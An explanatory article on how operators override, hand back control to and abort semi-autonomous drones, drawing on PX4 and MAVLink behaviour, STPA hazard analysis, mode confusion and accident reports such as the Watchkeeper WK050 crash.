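# Human override and mission abort in semi-autonomous drones

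## Override, handback and abort on a drone that flies itself

A semi-autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies its mission under its own software while a human operator watches and can step in. The software that chooses what the drone does next is called the mission policy, and it may be a stored list of waypoints or a trained neural network. The operator can issue an override to take over from the mission policy and fly the aircraft personally. A handback returns control to the policy. An abort ends the current task and starts a predefined safe response, such as flying home or landing. Either the operator or the onboard software can order an abort.

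A separate onboard computer, the flight controller, keeps the drone stable and turns commands into motor movements, wherever the commands come from. Its software is always in some mode, which determines who or what is steering and how the drone responds to each command. The same push on a stick can tilt the aircraft in one mode, accelerate it over the ground in another and do nothing in a third. An operator who mistakes one mode for another will therefore misjudge what a command does, which engineers call mode confusion.

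The YFQ-44A, a jet drone that the American company Anduril builds to accompany crewed fighters, illustrates how much flying the software now does. Anduril announced the aircraft's first flight on 31 October 2025. A company spokesperson told Janes (2025) that an operator supervised but nobody was flying it "behind the scenes with a stick and throttle". Shephard Media's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A successfully completes first flight test* quotes the company as describing the operator as "on the loop", not in it. Mobility Engineering's *Anduril Completes First Semi-Autonomous Flight of CCA Prototype* carries Anduril's statement that the same arrangement applies to every taxi and flight test, past and future. In Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A begins flight testing after 556 days*, the Anduril executive Jason Levin says that, without human command, the aircraft carries out the mission plan,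 manages flight control and throttle, and returns to land "at the push of a button".

These are a manufacturer's descriptions of its own product, and the practice is not universal even within one programme. Defense One (2025) reported that General Atomics flew its competing aircraft in August 2025 without semi-autonomy, while Anduril blamed its later date on software problems. A semi-autonomous aircraft leaves its operator with a few buttons, so a great deal depends on what each button does. Some human decisions also move to before take-off. *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a US Navy demonstration on 10 September 2026 in which planners set roles, timing, authorities and limitations, and software translated them into a plan that an MQ-20 Avenger drone could execute.

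### From the operator's screen to the motors

A smaller drone is easier to follow in detail. This example uses a 6 kg inspection quadcopter that cruises at 15 m/s at a height of 60 m and draws 700 W, so each kilometre of cruise takes 67 s and uses about 13 watt-hours. Its radio link to the operator has a delay of 0.2 s each way. The quadcopter runs PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and halfway through an inspection the operator wants it to return home.

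The operator works at a ground station, a computer with a map and a row of buttons. On the *Fly View* screen of QGroundControl, a common ground-station program, the operator presses the Return button and then drags a slider to confirm. The program encodes the request as a message in MAVLink, a protocol that PX4 shares with ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. Under MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, a command message contains a command number and up to seven parameters. The message crosses the radio link in 0.2 s, during which the drone flies 3 m. The flight controller checks the command and sends back an acknowledgement that it is accepted, in progress, or rejected with a reason. If no acknowledgement arrives, the ground station resends the command a set number of times before giving up. The round trip takes 0.4 s, so the ground station has to wait at least that long between attempts to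 avoid repeating commands that have already arrived.

In MAVLink, "accepted" means that a command is valid and the drone will attempt to carry it out, not that the attempt will succeed. The acknowledgement also repeats the command number without the parameters, so a ground station that requests two mode changes in quick succession cannot tell which one the drone has accepted. Mathieu (2025) raised this problem with other MAVLink developers in *Question about handling command ACK ambiguity*, and one of them suggested reading the actual mode from the heartbeat, a short status message. The heartbeat is better evidence, but it comes late because each device sends it only once a second, according to ArduPilot's *MAVLink Basics*. After the operator confirms, the command takes 0.2 s to reach the drone, the next heartbeat can be up to 1 s away, and it takes another 0.2 s to return. The drone can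 cover 21 m in those 1.4 s.

Once the flight controller has entered its return mode, it produces setpoints, which are target values for position, speed and so on. A chain of control loops works these down to the motors, as PX4's *Controller Diagrams* lays out:

1. The position controller compares the target position with the estimated one and asks for a velocity, up to a maximum.
2. The velocity controller turns the velocity error into an acceleration, which the software converts into a total thrust and a tilt. Vertical thrust comes first. If the maximum thrust is T and the vertical part takes Tz, the horizontal part can have at most √(T² − Tz²), so the drone gives up sideways acceleration before it gives up height.
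3. The attitude controller compares the actual tilt with the target and asks for a rate of rotation.
4. The rate controller works out the turning effort needed, and a final step, control allocation, divides it among the four motors.

The mode determines where in this chain a command enters. In some modes the drone bypasses the position loop, and the operator's stick supplies a value further down the chain.

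The mission policy joins the same path at the setpoints. On PX4, it can run on a companion computer, a second onboard computer with more processing power, and register with the flight controller as an additional mode. While that mode is active, its setpoints feed the control loops. Only one program controls the vehicle at a time, and the operator can take control from the policy at any moment by commanding a switch to another mode. Every override works through this switch, after which the flight controller stops using the policy's output, even if the policy keeps computing.

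A policy can control the drone at different levels. In the example drone, the policy sends destinations, so the flight controller's speed and acceleration limits still apply. PX4 also accepts direct motor values, and a policy that sends those must also keep the aircraft upright. PX4's *Flight Modes (Developers)* advises developers to keep safety-critical modes such as Return off the companion computer, but it also lets them replace Return with a "better" version that runs there, with the original as a fallback if the replacement crashes. The ground station cannot distinguish the two versions. The fallback does not protect against a replacement that keeps running but flies to the wrong place.

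### Steering and supervising

Steering a drone and supervising one place very different demands on the communication link. ETSI's *Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) support in 3GPP* (2024), a European standard for controlling drones over mobile networks, quantifies these demands.

| Way of controlling the drone | Interval between commands | Permitted delay, one way | Video needed for control |
|---|---|---|---|
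| Direct stick steering | 40 ms | 40 ms | Yes |
| Steering to waypoints | 1 s or more | 1 s | No |
| Automatic flight under a traffic-management system | 1 s | 5 s | Not specified |

When an operator steers a drone by stick beyond line of sight, the video may be at most 140 ms old. In automatic flight, ETSI allows gaps in the traffic-management link of up to 30 s in one direction and 300 s in the other.

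The example drone's delay of 0.2 s is five times the limit for stick steering but only a fifth of the limit for waypoint steering. Its operator sees the drone 3 m behind its actual position, and a correction takes effect 3 m further on. An operator can still fly it "manually", but only through several layers of automation that make the fast adjustments on board. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* describes a Position mode designed for this, in which the sticks command acceleration over the ground. When the operator lets go, the drone levels, brakes to a stop and holds its place against the wind.

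### What the three commands do in practice

The quickest way to override a multicopter is to move a stick quickly. By default, according to PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)*, moving the sticks fast enough during a mission switches the drone to Position mode. Moving a stick through half its travel in about half a second is enough. Holding a stick still does not trigger the switch, however far over it is.

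The rule for overriding the drone changes during a failsafe, an automatic response to a problem such as a low battery or the loss of the link that carries commands to the drone. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most failsafes begin with a few seconds of hovering to give the operator time to notice and intervene. Moving the sticks during those seconds does not override the failsafe, and in most cases the operator has to select another mode. The stick movement that worked before the failsafe therefore stops working when the operator has some reason to hurry.

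When an operator hands control back by continuing a paused mission, PX4 normally sends the multicopter from its present position towards the waypoint it was heading for before. If it was taking survey pictures, it goes back to the last waypoint it passed and flies the leg again, so that the survey has no gap. If the operator has meanwhile flown round to the far side of a mast, the new straight path may run through the mast in either case. Two QGroundControl commands are also easy to confuse. "Continue" restarts a paused mission in the air, whereas "Resume" rebuilds and uploads the mission after a landing partway through, for example to change the battery.

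Control can also return to the software without a handback. PX4 lets developers write an executor, a program that runs several modes in sequence. A failsafe interrupts the executor, which becomes active again if the fault clears. An operator who saw the drone stop for a weak signal and began planning a way home could then find it resuming its task.

Aborts differ mainly in severity. PX4 ranks its failsafe actions from least to most severe: warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight, which is deliberate and irreversible. QGroundControl offers the operator a similar range with Pause, Return, Land and Emergency Stop, and it warns that Emergency Stop will make the vehicle crash.

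Even a pause, the mildest intervention, requires stopping distance. PX4 gives the nominal stopping distance as v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. If the example drone brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 37.5 m to stop from cruise speed. The two link delays add 6 m, so a drone that appears on the screen to be 40 m from an obstacle will hit it, even if the operator pauses it instantly.

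### Overriding the policy and switching off a protection

Some manufacturers also use "override" for the command that switches off a protection, which is an automatic function that prevents a specific danger, such as leaving the permitted area or hitting the ground. A clearer name for this command is "protection inhibit". Unlike an override, which gives the operator control and leaves the protections working, an inhibit turns one protection off and may leave the mission policy flying the drone.

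A geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, shows the difference between overriding a protection and inhibiting it. The development version of PX4 has an inner and an outer geofence. If the drone crosses the inner fence and stops, the operator can override the stop by switching modes and taking over. The inner fence still acts at the next crossing, and the outer fence keeps its own, usually harsher, response. To inhibit the protection, someone would have to set the fence's action to "None". Rudol and Doherty's *Bridging the mission-control gap* puts such limits for rescue drones into the step that generates setpoints, so the same boundary applies to a planned route and to an operator's joystick.

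Names in real software do not follow this distinction. One of PX4's "configuration overrides" postpones non-essential failsafes, for instance so that a winch can finish its work despite a low battery. The mission software suspends the safeguard without the operator's confirmation. This is not a protection inhibit in the strict sense, but the effect on the drone is much the same.

### Six modes and the design problem

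The example drone has six modes, close to those that PX4 provides. ArduPilot's *Flight Modes* lists much the same set under slightly different names.

| Mode | What steers | What the drone does | Nearest PX4 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISSION | Mission policy | Carries out the inspection | Mission, or a companion-computer mode |
| HOLD | Flight controller | Stops and hovers | Hold |
| MANUAL | Operator | Follows the sticks; brakes and hovers when the operator releases them | Position |
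| RETURN | Flight controller | Climbs to a safe height, flies home and lands | Return |
| LAND | Flight controller | Descends and lands where it is | Land |
| TERMINATE | Nothing | Stops its motors for good | Flight termination, a failsafe action |

An override puts the drone in MANUAL, and a handback puts it in MISSION. An abort puts it in HOLD, RETURN, LAND or TERMINATE, and it cannot leave TERMINATE.

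Counting the four aborts separately, there are six commands, and the operator may issue any of them in any of six modes, which gives 36 combinations. The drone's position fix may also be good or lost, its battery healthy or low, and a protection idle or active, which raises the total to 288. Many of these cases are trivial, but others are awkward, and unless the designer decides in advance how the drone should respond, its response will be whatever the code happens to produce.

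The design problem is to make each command do what the operator intends, whatever state the drone is in. An operator may press Return because the drone has lost its position and is drifting, but Return needs a position, and PX4 will not enter a mode whose requirements the drone does not meet. Pause stops most operations, but in QGroundControl it cannot stop a flight to a point the operator picked on the map. A command to terminate may do nothing, because PX4 disables flight termination by default until someone resets a parameter. When an operator's command conflicts with a failsafe, the drone needs a rule for which takes priority.

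## Finding where operator and automation can conflict

Before writing that rule, the designer needs a list of situations where the operator, the mission policy and the failsafes can work against each other. Many older safety methods start from a broken part and trace its effects. They can miss accidents in which nothing has broken, such as when an operator presses Return, the drone climbs as its software specifies, and it hits the bridge above it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for dangerous commands as well as failed parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps, which apply to both people and software.

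### Losses, hazards and the control loop

The first step is to list the losses that the people with a stake in the system will not accept. For the inspection quadcopter, these are injury to a person, damage to property, loss of the drone and an unfinished inspection. The analyst then names the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Three are enough for this example:

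- H-1: The drone comes too close to a structure, the ground or a person.
- H-2: The drone leaves its permitted area.
- H-3: The drone has less energy than it needs to reach a safe landing place.

This list excludes causes of hazards, such as a faulty battery cell or a distracted operator, because an analyst who starts with causes tends to miss other causes. Reversing each hazard also gives a first safety constraint. For H-3, the constraint is that the drone must always keep enough energy to reach a safe landing place.

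The second step is to draw the control loops, with commands running down the diagram and feedback running up. In the example drone, the operator is at the top, followed by the mission policy, the flight controller and the motors. An override is a second line from the operator to the flight controller that bypasses the policy. Each controller also has a process model, which is its representation of whatever it controls. The operator's process model includes the drone's mode, position and battery level, and some of this information can be more than a second old because of the heartbeat's timing.

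The diagram alone can expose a flaw. It has three lines into one box because the operator, the mission policy's executor and the failsafes can all change the quadcopter's mode, so the designer has to ask what happens when two of these issue conflicting commands. Leveson and Thomas discuss a related arrangement in which several operators can each abort an operation directly. No operator has to wait for a superior's permission, but each may assume that another has already acted.

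### Four ways to get an abort wrong

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The context is essential because engineers would leave out a command that was always unsafe. It must also describe the actual state of the world, such as "while the drone is under a bridge deck." An operator's belief that the sky is clear is a possible cause, which belongs to the next step.

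A command can be unsafe when it is not given, when it is given in the wrong situation, when it comes too early, too late or out of order, or when it stops too soon or lasts too long. The table gives one case of each for the example drone's aborts.

| Kind of unsafe action | Case | Hazard | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not pause the drone while the mission policy flies it at cruise speed towards a crane that is not on its map | H-1 | At cruise speed, the drone must warn the operator at least 74 m from an obstacle and must start braking by itself at least 40 m away |
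| Given wrongly | The operator commands Return while the drone is under a bridge deck, and it climbs into the deck | H-1 | Return must not begin with a climb unless the space above is clear |
| Given at the wrong time | The ground station resends an old Return command after the operator has taken manual control | H-1, H-2 | A newer operator command must cancel any older one that is still awaiting acknowledgement |
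| Stopped too soon or held too long | The operator keeps the drone in HOLD until it can no longer fly home | H-3 | The drone must leave HOLD for RETURN while it still has enough energy for the trip and a landing reserve |

The 74 m in the first case covers the 30 m the drone flies during the 2 s allowed for the operator to notice the warning and respond, plus the 43.5 m it needs to stop when the pause command is sent over the link. Braking on board avoids the link delays and needs only 37.5 m, so the automatic stop need not begin until 40 m.

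Conflicts caused by a resent command are harder to foresee. They can occur even when the operator and the software both follow their instructions. For example, the operator presses Return and the drone obeys, but its acknowledgement never reaches the ground station. The operator then sees the drone heading for a mast and moves the sticks to take over. The ground station, still without an acknowledgement, sends Return again, and the drone leaves MANUAL and resumes its course towards the mast.

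For the last case, suppose the drone is 2 km from home with 40 watt-hours left above its landing reserve, flies at 15 m/s, and draws 700 W whether hovering or cruising. It can hover for E/P − d/v, or about 72 s, where E is the available energy, P the power, d the distance home and v the speed over the ground. A headwind of 5 m/s on the way home cuts that to about 6 s. A fixed time limit on HOLD would therefore be either shorter than necessary in calm air or unsafe in a headwind, so the drone has to keep recalculating the limit.

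Only commands with a duration can stop too soon or last too long. Return and Terminate are single events, so an analyst marks this kind of danger as not applicable to them. If the software had separate commands to start and end a hover, a hover that lasted too long would appear as an "end" command given too late.

Leveson and Thomas write that the four kinds of error are provably complete, but this does not guarantee that an analyst will think of every context. The quadcopter's 288 combinations amount to 48 contexts for each of its six commands. Three kinds of error apply to the return command, so the analyst has 144 questions to answer for that command alone, but none of the 48 contexts includes a bridge.

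Whether a command is safe depends on context, and two reasonable commands can together cause a crash. In June 2012, for example, a Raven, a small drone belonging to the US Department of the Interior, crashed in Washington state, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The operator had sent it home to keep it away from a light aircraft. When the aircraft kept manoeuvring in its path, the operator brought the Raven lower, and it hit trees on the way.

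### From unsafe commands to their causes

In the fourth step, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could happen. A controller may fail physically, follow a flawed procedure, receive an unsafe command from another controller, or have a wrong process model. The analyst also asks why the drone might not carry out a correct command, for instance because the link drops or the drone has lost the position fix that Return needs.

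The operator who sends the drone up into the bridge deck may be using a map seen from above, which shows the drone as a symbol on top of the bridge and doesn't indicate that it is underneath. In that case, the remedy is a better display or an upward-facing sensor, and more training would do little. A wrong process model can also come from a display that looks normal. *Accident and Serious Incident Reports*, a collection of summaries, describes a drone that hit a concrete structure on a building site. The drone had probably not set its home point correctly, although the point looked right on the remote pilot's screen. Poor satellite positioning and compass performance added to the problem.

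An operator who fails to pause the drone may not know that anything is wrong. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) lists this among the open problems with small drones that rely on stored terrain data. The remote pilot has to spot early signs of trouble and judge whether the drone's behaviour is still acceptable while several uncertainties interact, and a large abort button does not help with that judgement.

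Leveson and Thomas also warn about controllers that assume an earlier command has worked. An operator who sees that the drone has "accepted" the Return command may look away before it starts flying home.

### Studies of people supervising drones

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies the four steps to a single operator who approves or rejects plans that software draws up for several drones. Johnson and colleagues found 130 causal scenarios, which led to 65 design recommendations and 64 open questions. In one scenario, a plan becomes urgent while it waits for approval and nothing alerts the operator. In another, the software revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes checking a version. They argue that simulation alone would be a poor way to find such problems early, because it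 reveals only what somebody has chosen to test. Their analysis used an abstract model rather than a particular drone, so the 130 scenarios are possibilities for a designer to investigate, and their number does not measure how dangerous such a system is.

*Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems* (Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues, 2021) starts instead with known system hazards from the literature and identifies where people are involved in them, so that developers of many kinds of small drone can reuse the results. The analysis has three main categories: human interaction points, where a person and the drone affect each other; mission modes; and hazard factors, which contribute to the danger. The paper arranges the results as hazard trees and identifies mitigations. For the example quadcopter, a branch under "too close to a structure" might lead to the operator confirming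 Return, then to MISSION mode, then to a map that does not show the bridge deck. A matching mitigation would be to display the planned climb before the operator confirms it.

Vierhauser and colleagues compared their trees with recent incidents reported by the media and regulators, and asked six experts to use them on drone scenarios. They concluded that the trees covered a wide variety of uses well and prompted people to think about safety. But six experts is a small panel, and reported incidents are a skewed sample because most mistakes end harmlessly and never reach a regulator. Murphy, Manzini and Peres, in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, counted 51 human errors in 34 missions flown after Hurricane Ian in 2022. None of the errors directly caused an aircraft failure.

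Jane Cleland-Huang, who worked on the hazard trees, also co-wrote *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026), which tries to handle unsafe commands as they arrive. The drone treats spoken, gestured or on-screen commands as requests. It first estimates its confidence that it has understood the command, then checks the manoeuvre against terrain, other drones and its own limits. If the path is unsafe, the drone shortens it until it is safe, or rejects the request. In an initial laboratory test, the system reliably interpreted voice and on-screen requests and carried them out safely.

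The design's distance limit can also mislead operators. A sideways request moves the drone at most 1 m, and the drone must stay within a set distance of an anchor point (5 m in the example given). But each new command resets the anchor, so ten requests to go right can take the drone 10 m away. The other checks still apply, but an operator who relies on the 5 m limit has the wrong process model. Filtering also suits small adjustments better than aborts, because the drone ignores any request it does not understand confidently, and wind could keep it from understanding a shouted "stop".

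### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a particularly troublesome kind of wrong process model. A mode error is an action that would be right in a different mode from the one the machine is in. Psychologists first studied these errors on simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user told them to. An autopilot can also change mode by itself when it reaches a set height or detects a danger, so an operator can become confused about the mode without touching anything. The resulting error is often a failure to step in. To avoid it, the operator has to know the current mode and anticipate the next one.

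Much of the evidence comes from airline pilots. In one experiment in the early 1990s, an instructor asked 20 pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. One of the four who did thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. Fourteen of the 20 already had considerable experience on the aircraft. The pilots only described the abort, and some said afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand, but most did not know that the automation would advance the throttles again.

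Leveson and her co-workers used findings like these to list six design features that can lead to mode confusion: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, poor feedback, limits on the operator's authority and unintended side effects. The list appears in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues.

An indirect mode change is one made by the automation without an explicit command from the operator. Rodriguez and colleagues found one in a model of an airliner's descent software. If the aircraft flies too fast near an altitude with a speed limit, the software stops the descent and levels off. It resumes the descent when the speed has fallen to 3 knots below the limit. The pilot sees a speed warning appear and disappear, but the mode display never changes. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest announcing "Stop Descent"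 and "Begin Descent", which would keep the mode change but make it easier to notice. Because the model was partly invented, it shows how to find such a flaw but not how often one causes problems for real pilots. The example drone does something very similar when it pauses its mission for a weak signal and resumes when the signal recovers.

An interface is ambiguous when one control has two meanings. The quadcopter's stick, for example, overrides a mission but not a failsafe that has just begun. For the Predator B that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006, the same lever adjusted a camera at one console and could cut off the fuel at another. Spoken commands can be ambiguous too, since "right" may mean the operator's right or the drone's. Nelson and colleagues resolve this by making the drone face the operator and interpret directions from the operator's point of view, so a drone told to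 go right moves to its own left.

Side effects are dangerous when the operator has no reason to expect them. Before an airliner crashed at Bangalore in 1990, a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. At that point, the selection also put the aircraft into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew noticed 10 s before impact, too late to recover. Switching off a protection can also have side effects, which was an issue in the crash of the British Army's Watchkeeper WK006.

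Examining the software alone will miss some of these traps. Rodriguez and colleagues compared three descriptions of the same system: what the software does, what a pilot would expect from reading the manual, and what the pilot has to do at each step. The manual and the software specification disagreed about what triggers the change from cruise to early descent, so even a pilot who had learned the manual perfectly would have been wrong about the trigger. Model checking, an exhaustive computer search of a system's possible states, can automate part of this work.

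The problem persists in newer interfaces. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, names mode error as one of two main failures when control is transferred. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) warns of moments during such transfers when neither the human nor the AI fully understands the situation. Both describe a known difficulty, but neither passage measures how often it causes harm.

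### What the analysis misses

STPA is a worst-case method that does not estimate probabilities. A team with 130 scenarios can rank them by the severity of the possible loss, but it needs other evidence to judge which are likely. The control diagram shows who commands what but not the physical layout, so the analysis includes a bridge deck or a passing helicopter only if somebody thinks of it.

Drawing the operator as a single box can hide further problems that may emerge only in training. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of STPA extended to cover coordination to study a Norwegian military course in which operators managed up to three drones and swapped between two roles. Some operators could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion, which delayed tasks. Others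 missed cues because the system produced too many alerts. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the link failed or the battery ran low, but operators were unsure whether the drones would continue their tasks and which sensors they would prioritise. Stensrud and colleagues recommend clearer signs of authority and task status, but did not test whether these would reduce the errors.

Testing can reveal other omissions. *HIFuzz* (2023) applies fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unexpected inputs, to the human side of drone operations. It starts with simulated operators and progresses to real people and real flights. Some mistakes are discovered only through an accident. *Accident and Serious Incident Reports* includes a drone that crashed shortly after take-off at Solent Airport in May 2020 because its operator had switched off the transmitter. An analysis limited to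 the on-screen controls would have missed this action.

Fixing one hazard can also create another, so Johnson and colleagues repeat the analysis after every design change. The example drone must leave HOLD by itself when its energy runs low, which introduces an indirect mode change. The operator may be keeping the drone in HOLD because a helicopter is crossing its route home. A countdown on the screen would warn the operator, and a button to land on the spot would offer an alternative, but that button is another abort command, which the operator could press while the drone is over a road.

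## Choosing what an abort makes the aircraft do

Every abort response depends on certain equipment and conditions, and the fault that leads to the abort may already have removed them. Landing on the spot is dangerous over a road, and returning home is dangerous when the battery cannot last the trip. The table compares five responses for the inspection quadcopter. One of them, divert, means flying to a landing place other than home. The quadcopter has no separate divert mode, but PX4 can treat it as a form of Return that goes to a stored safe point.

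| Response | What it needs | When it is the wrong choice | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Position fix, energy, wind the drone can fly against | The battery is low, or another aircraft is approaching | Yes |
| Return | Position fix, compass, correct home point, clear route, energy for the whole trip | The drone is under a structure or faces a strong headwind | Yes, while the link works |
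| Divert | As for return, plus a landing place known to be clear | People or vehicles have moved onto the landing place | Yes, but the drone may no longer have the energy to fly home |
| Land at once | Height measurement, clear ground below | The drone is over a road, a crowd or water | Yes, until just before touchdown |
| Terminate | Nobody anywhere the drone could fall | The drone can still make a controlled landing | No |

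An operator needs the radio link to order any of these responses, but the drone can complete most of them alone once the order arrives. Hold is the exception, because someone or something still has to decide what the drone does next.

Holding position also takes more control than it seems to. On 14 July 2023, a pilot in Melbourne launched 500 light-show drones that had a wind limit of 8 m/s. In *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the wind in the show area was more than twice that limit. Drones drifted out of place and collided. The pilot's first hold command failed because the pilot had not selected any drones to receive it. A second command, five seconds later, reached every drone still connected, but within about a minute the ground station had lost contact with almost 400 of them. Some were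 holding, some were trying to return and others were landing where they were. A total of 427 drones went into the harbour.

None of these responses could work properly in wind too strong for the drones to fly against. It would probably have been better to abort half a minute earlier, when the first position errors had appeared and the drones were still above their launch site on land. The operator has since added several points in the launch sequence at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

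Of the abort actions, return depends on the most equipment. In *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes an earlier accident to a DJI Matrice 600, which dropped into manual flight after a "GPS Compass" error. By the time the pilot realised the return command was having no effect, the drone was out of sight. It drifted with the wind until it hit the roof of a house.

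A compass fault can disable both the pilot's controls and the automatic return. The ATSB's *Loss of control and collision with terrain involving DJI Inspire 2* (2022) describes a drone whose compass suffered magnetic interference about a second after take-off at Darling Harbour, Sydney. The drone accelerated to 94 km/h and shattered a hotel window 330 m away, and flying glass slightly injured a guest. The ATSB says switching to fully manual mode might have restored control. Under the operator's procedures, the pilot should also have stopped the motors with a combined stick movement once everything else had failed, but the pilot did not remember trying this.

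A drone that has lost its position can often still measure its height and stay level, so it can land, but it drifts with the wind on the way down. From 60 m at 1 m/s, the descent takes a minute, and a 5 m/s wind can carry the drone 300 m. Descending at 3 m/s to a height of 10 m and then slowing to 1 m/s would reduce the drift to about 130 m.

Choosing where to divert is a separate problem. Mejias and Roberts (2026) point out in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that the nearest landing site is not always the safest. An autonomous aircraft has to find possible sites, judge the risk to people, vehicles and buildings at each, and reach the one it chooses, perhaps with a fault on board. A small drone can avoid much of this work by storing sites that its operator inspected before take-off, although a parked car, for example, may have blocked a site since the inspection.

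### Checking the energy before flying home

Before it accepts Return, the drone can check whether it has the energy to finish:

E = (1 + m) × P × (d/(v − w) + t)

Here E is the energy needed, m the safety margin, P the power, d the distance, v the airspeed, w the headwind and t the landing time. For the example drone, P is 700 W, v is 15 m/s, t is 60 s and m is 0.3. Suppose it has 100 watt-hours (Wh) left and is 4 km from home, with another landing place 1.5 km away in the same direction.

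| Response | Headwind | Flight time before landing | Energy without margin | Energy with 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, 4 km | None | 267 s | 64 Wh | 83 Wh |
| Return, 4 km | 5 m/s | 400 s | 89 Wh | 116 Wh |
| Divert, 1.5 km | 5 m/s | 150 s | 41 Wh | 53 Wh |
| Land at once | Any | 0 s | 12 Wh | 15 Wh |

In still air, the drone can fly home. In a 5 m/s headwind it fails the check and should divert, even though it would reach home with 11 Wh left if the wind, battery and power consumption all matched the calculation. The margin is small, although an operator might reasonably object to losing the return flight because of it. With 100 Wh, the drone passes the check in headwinds up to about 3 m/s, and the flight home would use all of its energy in a headwind of about 6 m/s. The margin therefore covers an error of only about 3 m/s in the wind estimate, and it must also cover an ageing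 battery, a detour and the climb at the start of Return.

With the 5 m/s wind behind it on the outward flight, the drone covers the 4 km in 200 s and uses 39 Wh. An operator who watches only the battery gauge may expect the trip home to use about the same amount, but it needs twice as much. The drone should repeat the check throughout the flight, using its latest estimate of the wind, and warn the operator before home is out of range. With 100 Wh and a 5 m/s headwind on the way back, home is out of range beyond 3.4 km, compared with 5 km in still air.

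The same check limits how long the drone can stay in HOLD. At 4 km from home in still air, it can hover for about 90 s before it starts using its margin.

### One button in different phases of flight

An operator under pressure may have time to press only one button. What that button does must change during the flight, because an action that is safe on the ground may be disastrous a few seconds later in the air. The crash of WK050 illustrates this. It was a British Army Watchkeeper, a fixed-wing surveillance drone that takes off and lands automatically.

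UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, a reprint of a BBC story, quotes the Ministry of Defence's findings. On 13 June 2018, WK050 touched down beyond the planned point at West Wales Airport and veered to the right. The onboard computer failed to register the landing, so as the aircraft approached the end of the runway, the software aborted the landing and began a go-around (a climb away for another attempt). The engine powered up and the aircraft left the ground, but the pilot cut the engine at a height of about 12 m. The aircraft glided across a road and hit a tree about 900 m beyond the landing point. It came down less than a mile from a school that was holding a sports day.

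The ministry concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". It added that if the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its go-around, and they could then have commanded another approach.

Both aborts were reasonable responses to an overrun. Cutting the engine is a sensible way to stop an aircraft that is rolling towards the end of a runway, and climbing away is sensible for one that has not landed. They were dangerous together because, once the software had started the climb, cutting the engine left the aircraft gliding at a height that allowed no choice of where to land. The Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* lists the phase of flight as "initial climb", although the aircraft had been on the runway moments before.

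The ministry's conclusion concerns the engine cut, which was the last event in the sequence. Before that, the software had failed to detect the touchdown, so it started a go-around from the ground. The prediction that the go-around would have succeeded may well be right, but it relies on software that had just misjudged a landing, and the pilot had only moments to decide whether to trust that software.

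For the example drone, a single Abort button could work as follows.

| Phase | What Abort does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground, motors turning | Stops the motors | The drone has nowhere to fall |
| Take-off, below 5 m | Lands straight down | The launch site is clear, and Return would begin with a climb |
| Cruise | Holds, then returns or diverts after the energy check | The drone has time to choose |
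| Inspection close to a structure | Holds, then backs out along its earlier path | A climb could hit the structure |
| Final descent | Stops descending and hovers | Somebody may have walked onto the landing place |
| After touchdown | Stops the motors | The drone must not take off again |

The drawback of this arrangement is that the button now does four or five different things, and a control with several meanings is a known cause of mode confusion. The designer can reduce this by showing the current action on the button, such as "Abort: land here" or "Abort: hold". An operator who has time to read the label then knows what will happen, and the response is still suitable if there is no time to read it.

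The button also depends on the software identifying the flight phase correctly, and WK050's computer did not register that the aircraft was on the ground. If the quadcopter's software instead registered a landing while the drone was still in the air, Abort would stop its motors. The software should therefore register a landing only when separate measurements, such as height, vertical speed and motor load, agree. If they disagree, it can reduce power gradually.

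Termination needs its own guarded control that always has the same effect. If the software could change or block that command based on its estimate of the flight phase, a wrong estimate could leave the operator unable to stop a runaway drone.

### How far the drone falls

When the motors stop, a quadcopter keeps its forward speed as it falls. Without air resistance, the time to fall from height h is √(2h/g), where g is 9.81 m/s². The example drone takes 3.5 s to fall from 60 m, and at 15 m/s it travels about 52 m forward in that time. The termination footprint is the region in which it could land.

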